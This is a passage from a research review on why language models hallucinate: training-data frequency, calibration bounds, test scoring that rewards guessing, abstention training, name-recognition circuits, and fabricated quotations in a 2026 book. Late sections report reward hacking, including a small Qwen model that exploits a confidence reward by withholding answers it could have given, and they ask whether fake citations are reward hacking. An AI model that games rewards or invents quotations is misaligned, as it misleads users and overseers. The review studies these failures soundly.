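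In the nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The 561-million-parameter models answered at most 1.4 percent of the supported questions correctly, and the number of supporting documents made no clear difference. A model apparently needs a certain size before repetition helps it much.

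*NanoKnow* also compares facts that are in the training data with facts that seem to be absent. One model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the expected answer to 19.6 percent of questions from Google searches that had supporting documents in the training data, and 0.8 percent of those that did not. Some questions in the second group are defective, such as one about "last year's" basketball champions, so missing text probably does not explain the whole gap.

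When Gu and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the same model's score on the supported questions rose from 19.6 to 46.8 percent, and frequency mattered less, though it still mattered somewhat. On the other question set, when the prompt included each question's original passage, the model answered 67 percent of the supported questions and 55 percent of the unsupported ones. Facts learned in training seem to help a model even when the prompt contains the answer, although the unsupported questions may also be harder.

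### Invented facts

Researchers who invent a fact can control exactly how often it appears in a model's training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, one of which was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They used a language model to help turn each fact into 200 to 300 short documents in the style of advertisements, news items and forum replies. They mixed these documents into the ordinary training text of models with 360 million parameters, at different rates for different facts. They then tested the models with four-choice questions that had not appeared in training.

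Accuracy was about 34 percent on facts the models had never seen, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. With repeated exposure to a fact, accuracy rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 96 percent near 1,000. The ordinary training text contained nothing about Arqous, and the researchers chose which facts to repeat, so neither fame nor difficulty can explain the rise.

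The figure of 300 exposures is not a general threshold. The models only had to choose among four answers, which is easier than producing one. They also trained on only 7.2 billion tokens, about 800 times fewer than Olmo 3's pretraining used, so there was less other text to overwrite the facts. A second set of questions, about invented people with common names, gave a flatter curve that started at 60 percent and levelled off around 87 percent. Gaber and colleagues suspect interference from real people with those names, or flaws in the questions.

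This curve is still much steeper than the one Kandpal and colleagues found in natural text. Gaber and colleagues suggest that the document counts for natural text are inflated, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating where Dante was born. Every planted document, by contrast, states or implies its fact.

By controlling how often a model sees each fact, researchers can also measure how much it can store. In later experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. For example, identifying one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of very different sizes had stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store roughly 240 million such facts.

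Allen-Zhu and Li count each encounter with a fact as an exposure, whether the encounters come in one pass through the data or several. One pass through Wikipedia could expose a model to the name of the US capital a thousand times. A sentence that occurs only in Judge Oduya's opinion gets one exposure per pass. A model may not learn a fact it has seen once, even if it has spare capacity, so the 2-bit figure is little help in predicting whether it would store that sentence.

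### Deleting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, removing documents about real facts from the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They divided trivia questions into bands by number of relevant documents and drew 100 questions from each band. They then deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any sampled question, trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text, and asked both models the same questions.

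The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion changed little there. Because both models answered the same questions, differences in difficulty cannot explain the drop. This is the most direct evidence that models need the relevant documents to recall real facts.

The deletion removed about 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues didn't report results for questions whose documents remained in the training data, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also removed all the relevant documents at once, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as a fact becomes gradually rarer. The evidence for that comes from the invented facts, though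 only for small models.

### A formula for model size and topic size

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could see the background text. The estimate varied with the models and questions used, and the paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, as an example. In the PopQA study, larger models did hardly any better on the least popular subjects.

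Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest was energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, and the narrowest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service evaluated the 8,913 references that the models produced. Each received a quality score between 0 and 1, which combined its match to a real publication with its relevance to the topic. The formula is:

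quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the model's number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The researchers fitted the formula to 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and obtained α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Dense models use all their parameters for every token. The fitted values agree with the measured scores if P is in billions.

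For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 works, the terms add up to 2.96 + 2.30 − 5.19 = 0.07, which gives a quality of 0.52. For a topic 100 times rarer, with 1,000 works, the sum is −0.85 and the quality falls to 0.30. To reach 0.52 on the rarer topic, the model would need about 418 billion parameters, roughly four times as many.

Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which give a similar answer. In the Llama family, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across all 16 models, it rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in topic size. By these slopes, quality is 0.16 lower for a topic 100 times rarer, and a model needs about five times as many parameters to make up the difference. The lines are less steep than the middle of the curve, where the slopes are 0.37 and 0.115, because they also average over its flat parts.

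Model size alone explained 42 percent of the variation in quality among the dense models, and adding topic size raised that to 60 percent. Much of the rest must come from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have versions with 8 billion parameters, but the Llama model scored 0.32 and the Qwen model 0.05.

The formula draws on the idea of superposition, which means that a model represents more facts than it has dimensions. A dimension here is one of the separate numbers that make up its internal activations. If every fact had its own dimension, the model could read one without disturbance from the rest. Since the facts have to share, each corresponds to a direction that partly overlaps with many others:

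readout for a fact = its own signal + overlap with all the other facts

Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows with its frequency in training, and that the model recalls the fact when this signal exceeds the interference from other facts. Random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model with four times as many dimensions has half the interference from any one other fact. They present this as motivation for the formula rather than proof, because other mechanisms could produce the same S-shaped curve.

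The curve could also explain why studies disagree about the benefit of larger models. It predicts small gains for facts far below the threshold for recall, larger gains for those near it, and small gains again for facts that most models already recall. The least popular PopQA subjects may lie in the low, flat part of the curve. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that larger models improved on facts mentioned in at least 100 passages but hardly at all on rarer ones. At the high end, Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences, but not consistently on more frequent ones. These studies measure frequency in different units, so no one has placed their results on a single curve.

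DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the dense models it was based on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relation in reverse, estimating undisclosed parameter counts from how well models recall increasingly obscure facts.

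There are two reasons to be careful with the effect of topic size. First, the study is observational, and S counts the publications on a topic, not its mentions in any model's training data. Second, the models could choose which references to list. On a broad topic they could list ten famous works, but on a topic with 32 works they had to recall nearly a third of the literature or list something less relevant. This difference may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

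The scoring seems sound. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the published comparison with human raters leaves out his ratings. The service agreed with the raters 94 percent of the time and never accepted a fabricated reference.

### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because it has learned a similar and much more common one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes this effect for pairs of statements that share most of their wording and differ in a short part. The model responds to the shared wording and gives the answer from the more common statement. In PopQA, for example, models often answered "red" when asked about an object's colour.

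Suppose that 100 training passages discuss a carrier's duty to inspect cargo. Of these, 99 go on to quote a leading opinion by another judge, and one quotes Judge Oduya. A model could ignore the judge's name and give the leading quotation a probability of 0.99 and Judge Oduya's 0.01. Its average training loss on this choice would be only 0.06. If each judge were quoted in 50 passages, the loss from ignoring the name would be 0.69. Training therefore does little to make the model use the name when one quotation is much more common than the other.

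*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines relative popularity as the number of examples of the dominant statement divided by the number of examples of the rare one. In the cargo example, this ratio is 99. According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the share of wrong answers rises linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity, so it increases as much when the ratio goes from 10 to 100 as when it goes from 100 to 1,000.

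This differs from the simple rarity explanation because a fact's frequency relative to similar facts matters as well as its own count. A model could recall a fact with 1,000 mentions correctly if nothing resembles it, but could get it wrong if a similar fact has a million. A study that records only how often each fact appears would miss this effect.

Both papers also report that overshadowing gets worse as models grow. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* attributes this to stronger generalisation, since a larger model more quickly extends the common pattern to cases where it doesn't apply. Overshadowing can worsen with size even though Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more, because overshadowing experiments look only at facts with a dominant competitor, while the reference test covers whatever a model lists. A larger model could know more obscure court opinions overall and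 still confuse one of them with a leading case on the same point.

### What the counts miss

Each study used a different stand-in for the number of times a model encountered a fact:

| Study | What counts as one occurrence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | A document that mentions subject and answer | It may not state the fact |
| *When Not to Trust Language Models* | A view of the subject's Wikipedia page | It measures readers' interest, not training text |
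| Gottesman and colleagues | A passage that mentions both, even indirectly | It may not state the fact |
| Christoph and colleagues | A sentence that names both | It misses facts spread over several sentences |
| Gu and colleagues | A document that a language model judges to answer the question | The search stops at 100 documents |
| Smith and colleagues | A scholarly work on the topic | It does not track any single fact |
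| Gaber and colleagues | A planted document | It works only for invented facts |

The error can be large. Kandpal and colleagues read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33 percent of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. At that rate, only about 10 of every 30 documents counted for a fact would state it. An error of the same proportion at every frequency would only shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, but one that differs between rare and common facts would also make the slope wrong.

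Documents in other languages can further inflate the count of how often a fact appears. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic and planted facts in one language or both. In the 360-million-parameter model, an appearance in the other language counted only about 1 percent as much as one in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it counted about 6 percent as much. A French judgment that French newspapers report widely may therefore still be a rare fact when the question is in English, at least in models of this size.

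Even an accurate count of how often a fact appears in training doesn't guarantee that a model will recall it, because recall can also depend on the name used in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA, changing the name changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7 percent of pairs. Small changes in spelling or punctuation mattered less than pseudonyms and abbreviations.

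Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how often the particular name appeared in the training data, and often also on how often the person or thing appeared under any name. Models therefore share some knowledge between names, but not all of it. A user who asks about "the Corrigan case" could get a different answer from one who gives the full title, *Hallett v. Corrigan Freight*.

Public text can substitute fairly well for undisclosed training data when estimating how often a fact appeared in training. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Trivia is a favourable case because encyclopedias and websites cover the same famous subjects. If a developer licenses a database of court opinions or company filings, its training data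 may include many documents that the public collections lack, and public counts would understate how often the facts in them appeared in training.

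## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Sparse coverage in the training data can explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it then states a false one instead of saying it does not know. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers give three reasons why models guess. Pretraining teaches a model to give specific answers about as often as its training text does, even where the text never supplied the fact. This claim rests on a theorem about idealised data. Post-training could correct the habit, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores tend to produce models that guess. The support for this second claim is mostly an argument about incentives. Finally, experiments with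 a few models indicate that a familiar name can switch off a model's internal tendency to decline to answer, whether or not the model has the particular fact.

### Calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2023) developed the argument about pretraining in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. That 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. Birthdays are arbitrary, and so are most of the numbers in a legal citation.

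Whether missing facts lead to errors depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. For a model that writes text, let g(y) be the probability that the model produces the statement y, and p(y) the probability of that statement in the kind of text the model trained on. Kalai and Vempala call the model calibrated if, for every value z:

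average of p(y) over all statements with g(y) = z is equal to z

A calibrated model's probabilities only have to be right on average. A model that cannot tell someone's birthday from the other 364 dates can give all 365 the same probability and still be calibrated, although nearly every birthday it writes for that person will be false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability is calibrated if the calculation puts all statements into one group.

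Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration raises the training loss. If a model gives some group of statements too little probability overall, scaling up the whole group's probability lowers the loss, and training tends to make that change. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, but less so after reinforcement learning. However, choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing statements, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their form of calibration is impractical to measure for many models.

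### Facts that appear once

A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as:

sr = number of singletons / N

N is the number of training examples. Examples that reply "I don't know" count towards N but do not count as answers.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training data leaves out. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20 percent. By Turing's estimate, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays had not appeared before.

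A base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, learns to imitate that source. About 20 percent of the birthdays it states will therefore be for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nothing in its training makes one date more likely than another for these people, so it gets 364 out of 365 of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues makes this reasoning exact and extends it to questions and to "I don't know" replies, which the 2023 paper left out. With at least 99 percent probability, any learning algorithm produces a model for which:

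error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. To calculate δ, take the statements to which the model gives more than a certain cutoff probability, and compare their share of the model's output with their share of real text. The theorem has four conditions:

- The training data contains no false statements.
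- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The questions the model faces come from the same distribution as those in its training data.

For birthdays, m is 364. If the training data has 100 million birthday statements, the singleton rate is 20 percent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent. With 1 million statements, the correction for sample size grows from 0.015 to 0.118, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8 percent. At the same level of confidence, the 2023 bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. This is more than the singleton rate of 0.20, so the 2023 bound falls below zero and sets no minimum error rate for birthdays. It is informative only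 where false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for article titles.

To prove their bound, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier. They imagine a set of statements, half of them valid and half false, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. They then show, with V for the number of valid statements, that:

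error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − V/F − δ

A good model classifies spellings almost perfectly, so its minimum error rate when writing them is close to zero. If a birthday is absent from the training data, a calibrated model gives every date the same low probability and rejects them all, including the valid half of the set. The minimum error rate is twice this misclassification rate of one half, so nearly every such birthday that the model writes must be wrong.

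### Errors that the theorem does not explain

The theorem allows a model to get every singleton right. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear once, and errs only on facts that never appear. Its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate. If Judge Oduya's opinion in *Hallett* appears once in the training data, the theorem does not explain why a model would misquote it.

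Models also fail on facts that appear more than once in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues found many wrong answers even to questions with about ten relevant training documents, and Gaber and colleagues' small models needed hundreds of exposures to an invented fact. These failures come from the way networks store and retrieve facts, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem therefore supports the rarity explanation only for facts that are missing from the training data altogether.

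Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear several times in the training data, because authors, institutions and indexes all list them. If so, calibration does not require a model to invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible reason why models still do so. The same reasoning applies to leading court decisions, which later opinions cite repeatedly.

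The theorem also doesn't cover popular misconceptions, because it assumes that the training data is free of errors. The claim that Edison invented the light bulb is not a singleton, and a model that repeats it has learned its training text well. Kalai and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem, "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training reduces some of them.

Other errors do not come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted correctly. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors about a supplied document, because a model could in principle check its output against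 the text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in simulations where they controlled how many facts appeared only once. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The direction fits the theory. The singleton share alone would have predicted twice as many errors, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so the result does not contradict it. They then miscalibrated their models on purpose by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

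*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the stronger claim that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts it did not see in training. One version of the 2023 bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they are equally common. The error term in this version grows with the number of training documents, and for birthdays the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination after a few hundred documents. A model trained on a larger corpus may still hallucinate, but this version of the proof doesn't show that it must.

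A separate theory that doesn't rely on calibration concerns algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. It examines how much of the language they can cover without errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections of languages for which no algorithm can get below a chosen hallucination rate, however little of the language it covers. These collections are artificial, so the result doesn't predict an error rate for any real subject.

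### Scoring that rewards guesses

The strongest objection to applying the theorem to chatbots is that chatbots are not base models. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so it does not contradict the theorem. This leaves the question of why post-training has not made chatbots more like this program.

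Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a very poor guess is the better choice. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth offered partial credit at best.

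A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a test designer wants answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold t. The designer gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 40 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows how the expected score depends on the penalty.

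| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score for a 40 percent guess | Score for an 80 percent guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and in hallucination research. A newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

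Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated rule, it raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means less than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right.

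This experiment shows that scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't show that scoring caused the models' overconfidence, and in a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on test scores. But developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, while o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters of the questions wrong.

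*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both inability and incentives as causes but does not separate them by experiment. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. The study compares requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. Models are about equally poor at recalling anything useful in both cases, but the honest reply differs because only the first kind of request has an answer. The comparison therefore helps separate the effect of poor recall from the effect of training rewards.

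### Training models to abstain

If scoring encourages guesses, developers should be able to train models to abstain by changing the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by asking the model for a confidence p along with each answer. Software then withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. In one version, with v = 1 for a right answer and v = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

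reward = v − (p − v)²

Suppose a model's answer has a 40 percent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is −0.09. If it states 0.4, its average reward is 0.16, the highest possible for that answer. The model is still rewarded for answering correctly, but exaggerating its confidence now lowers its average reward.

Training with a single fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold. A model trained with a penalty of 3 will tend to withhold an answer it is 60 percent sure of, even from a user who wants its guess. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, and reports that an earlier method with the same aim failed to make behaviour vary with the threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt, along with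 instructions to be humble and truthful.

Models can also learn to exploit new rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives examples from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that did this with one confidence reward. By the end of training, it was withholding educated guesses on some questions. When a model abstains because of a flaw in the reward, its abstention is not a reliable sign that it does not know the answer.

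Poor confidence estimates don't seem to be the main reason models guess. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models under a range of penalties for wrong answers and found that their stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose and remained useful for ranking answers by reliability. But the models kept answering even when that confidence made abstaining the better choice. A simple rule for deciding when to answer based on stated confidence would have scored much higher, especially at penalties of 10 or more.

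### Features that recognise a name

Experiments on models' internal activations suggest where some of a model's decisions to guess or to say it does not know come from. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a direction in activation space that often corresponds to a concept people can recognise.

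The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models about their attributes. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored every feature:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

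Reversing the subtraction identified features that detect unknown entities. The best features worked across all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, a feature for known entities was active on the film title *12 Angry Men*, and a feature for unknown entities was active on the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect answers by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of the model processed a question. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

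The unknown-entity feature also interfered with recall. Certain components, called attention heads, normally carry an entity's attributes to where the model writes its answer. When the researchers strengthened the feature, these heads drew less on the entity's name, even for entities the model knew. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so the features must exist before post-training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism to trigger refusals.

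Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced the difference to a refusal that is active by default:

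1. The format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups and let the model answer.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation, the model named an apparently random sport, or in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan conversation, the model sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

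### Familiar names with missing facts

The circuit responds to the name rather than to the particular fact the user wants. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. The Karpathy question activated several "known entity" and "known answer" features, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

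A half-familiar name can therefore trigger enough recognition to stop a refusal even when the model cannot recall the fact, and the model then fills in the most plausible answer. In law, a question about Judge Oduya might trigger the default refusal because her name is so rare. A question about an obscure opinion by Potter Stewart is riskier, because his name is familiar from *Jacobellis* and the model could produce a fluent sentence in his style. Fame can increase recognition without improving recall, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a subject's overall coverage did not predict accuracy on its rarest facts.

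The evidence for this mechanism is limited. The Karpathy answer is a single case, and Ferrando and colleagues excluded the partly known entities that would have tested the idea most directly. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change features by large amounts to alter answers. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Michael Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

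The refusal features also respond to things other than missing knowledge. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that "I don't know" features became more active when the model role-played as a child, even though it could normally answer the question. A feature related to problem difficulty influenced them too. The circuit still fits test results in which models often decline questions about invented things but answer questions about obscure real ones.

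## Quotations and references attributed to named people

Questions about what someone said nearly always include a name, and a familiar name can prompt a model to answer even when it cannot recall the fact. Quotations are also harder to get right than most facts. A model can state that Paris is the capital of France in many ways, but an attributed quotation is correct only if the words are exact, the named person said or wrote them, and they come from the stated book, speech or interview. The exact words may appear in only one training document.

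### Exact wording

Suppose Judge Oduya's sentence about cargo is 30 tokens long, or roughly 22 words. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each token right, its chance of reproducing the whole sentence is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent per token, the chance is 21 percent. For a 60-token quotation at 99 percent per token, it is 55 percent. If the model also has a 90 percent chance of naming the right speaker and a 90 percent chance of naming the right source, its chance of getting the 30-token quotation, the speaker and the source all right is 60 percent at 99 percent per token.

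This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, but real errors cluster. A model usually completes a memorised sentence correctly once it has the first few words, but it soon departs from a sentence it has not memorised and then gets many of the later words wrong. Suppose a model has memorised half of its quotations and gets every token in them right, but has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right in the other half. Its average is still 95 percent per token, but 52 percent of its quotations are perfect instead of 21 percent. Only 4 percent of the quotations it has not memorised are perfect. A test that uses mostly famous quotations can therefore hide near-total failure on obscure ones.

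Paraphrases in the training data may make it harder for a model to recall a quotation exactly. Varied wording helps models recall ordinary facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies, but each paraphrase of a quotation gives the model another plausible way to continue the sentence, and usually only one continuation is correct. Translated sayings are an exception, because different translators may have published different wordings.

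### Invented, altered and misattributed quotations

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who directs a media nonprofit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth. A week later, The New York Times reported that it had found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. Its story also ran in the Miami Herald under the headline *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and took responsibility for the errors.

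Some of the quotations were invented. The book credits the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage that compares a language model to a mirror, but Swisher told the newspaper that she "never said that". It also attributes two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said that they do not appear in her book and are scientifically wrong.

Another quotation, attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre, mixed real and false wording. He confirmed the first part, which called efforts to undermine truth "a form of ideological supremacy", but had not said the second part verbatim. The book also quotes Meredith Broussard accurately but cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence* instead of the 2023 radio interview with *Marketplace Tech* in which she said the words.

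*QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of misattribution in which the generated text credits Frank Crane with a remark about learning by doing that comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Searching for the exact words would expose an invented quotation, but this one would return many matches, so the checker also has to verify the name. In the Broussard quotation, even the name is correct, and only checking the book would reveal the mistake.

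Swisher is well known, so models have probably trained on a lot of text by and about her. They may have learned her subjects and style from it without memorizing any particular sentence. McIntyre said the ideas in the quotations attributed to him were all "concordant with my work", as one would expect if a model had learned his views better than his words. However, the newspaper did not establish how each error arose.

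We also cannot calculate an error rate for this case, because the reports do not give the number of quotations in the book. In a second case, the Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of 53 newsletter posts by a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. This figure counts posts, each of which could contain several such quotations, and does not separate AI errors from other fabrication.

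### Naming the author of a quotation

Controlled measurements are scarce. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with supporting evidence. Only 25 examined attribution from a model's own memory, while 126 used sources from a user or a search (some papers did both). Of the papers reviewed, 13 percent dealt with quotation.

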